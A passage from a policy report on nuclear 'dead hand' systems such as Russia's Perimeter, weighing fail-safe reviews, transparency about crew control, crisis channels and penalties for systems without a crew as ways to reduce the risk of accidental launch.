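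Fail-safe reviews may achieve the most for the effort involved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether accidents, misjudgements or unauthorised people could cause a nuclear launch. A state can review its own systems without a rival's agreement and without showing anyone the results.

A review could also reduce the risk from a dead hand that already exists. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a crewed system whose safeguards can all fail from the same cause adds a yearly risk of 1 in 8,000, and fixing that fault cuts the risk to 1 in 200,000. A review with a 10% chance of finding and fixing the fault would avert about a 1 in 8,300 chance of nuclear war over ten years. That is nearly five times the benefit of the ban, mainly because the ban applies to a machine that nobody is likely to build. The comparison assumes that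 Perimeter still works roughly as Yarynich described and that it has such a fault, neither of which outsiders can confirm.

Reviews would be less reliable for a system that used AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately.

Russia could also be more open about how it arms Perimeter without revealing where the sensors are. It could state that the system needs a crew's decision, say who may switch it on, and promise to tell other governments when that happens. An enemy that knew the system was on would have a strong reason not to bomb command posts or cut communication lines. Shanahan points out that even the belief that a state is reducing human oversight can be destabilising. A credible statement about the crew would therefore help in peacetime too.

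Governments already have suitable channels. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches and major exercises among the tools nuclear diplomacy has produced. Russia would have to explain the procedure well before a crisis, because a sudden message that the dead hand was on could look like preparation for war. Russia insists that any exchange of information about military AI be voluntary, but it could choose to make this statement.

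Penalties can discourage openness, because a government that expects sanctions for admitting to a dead hand will say nothing about it. Other states could avoid this by threatening penalties only for systems without a crew. Russia could then describe Perimeter's crew without being punished for the system.
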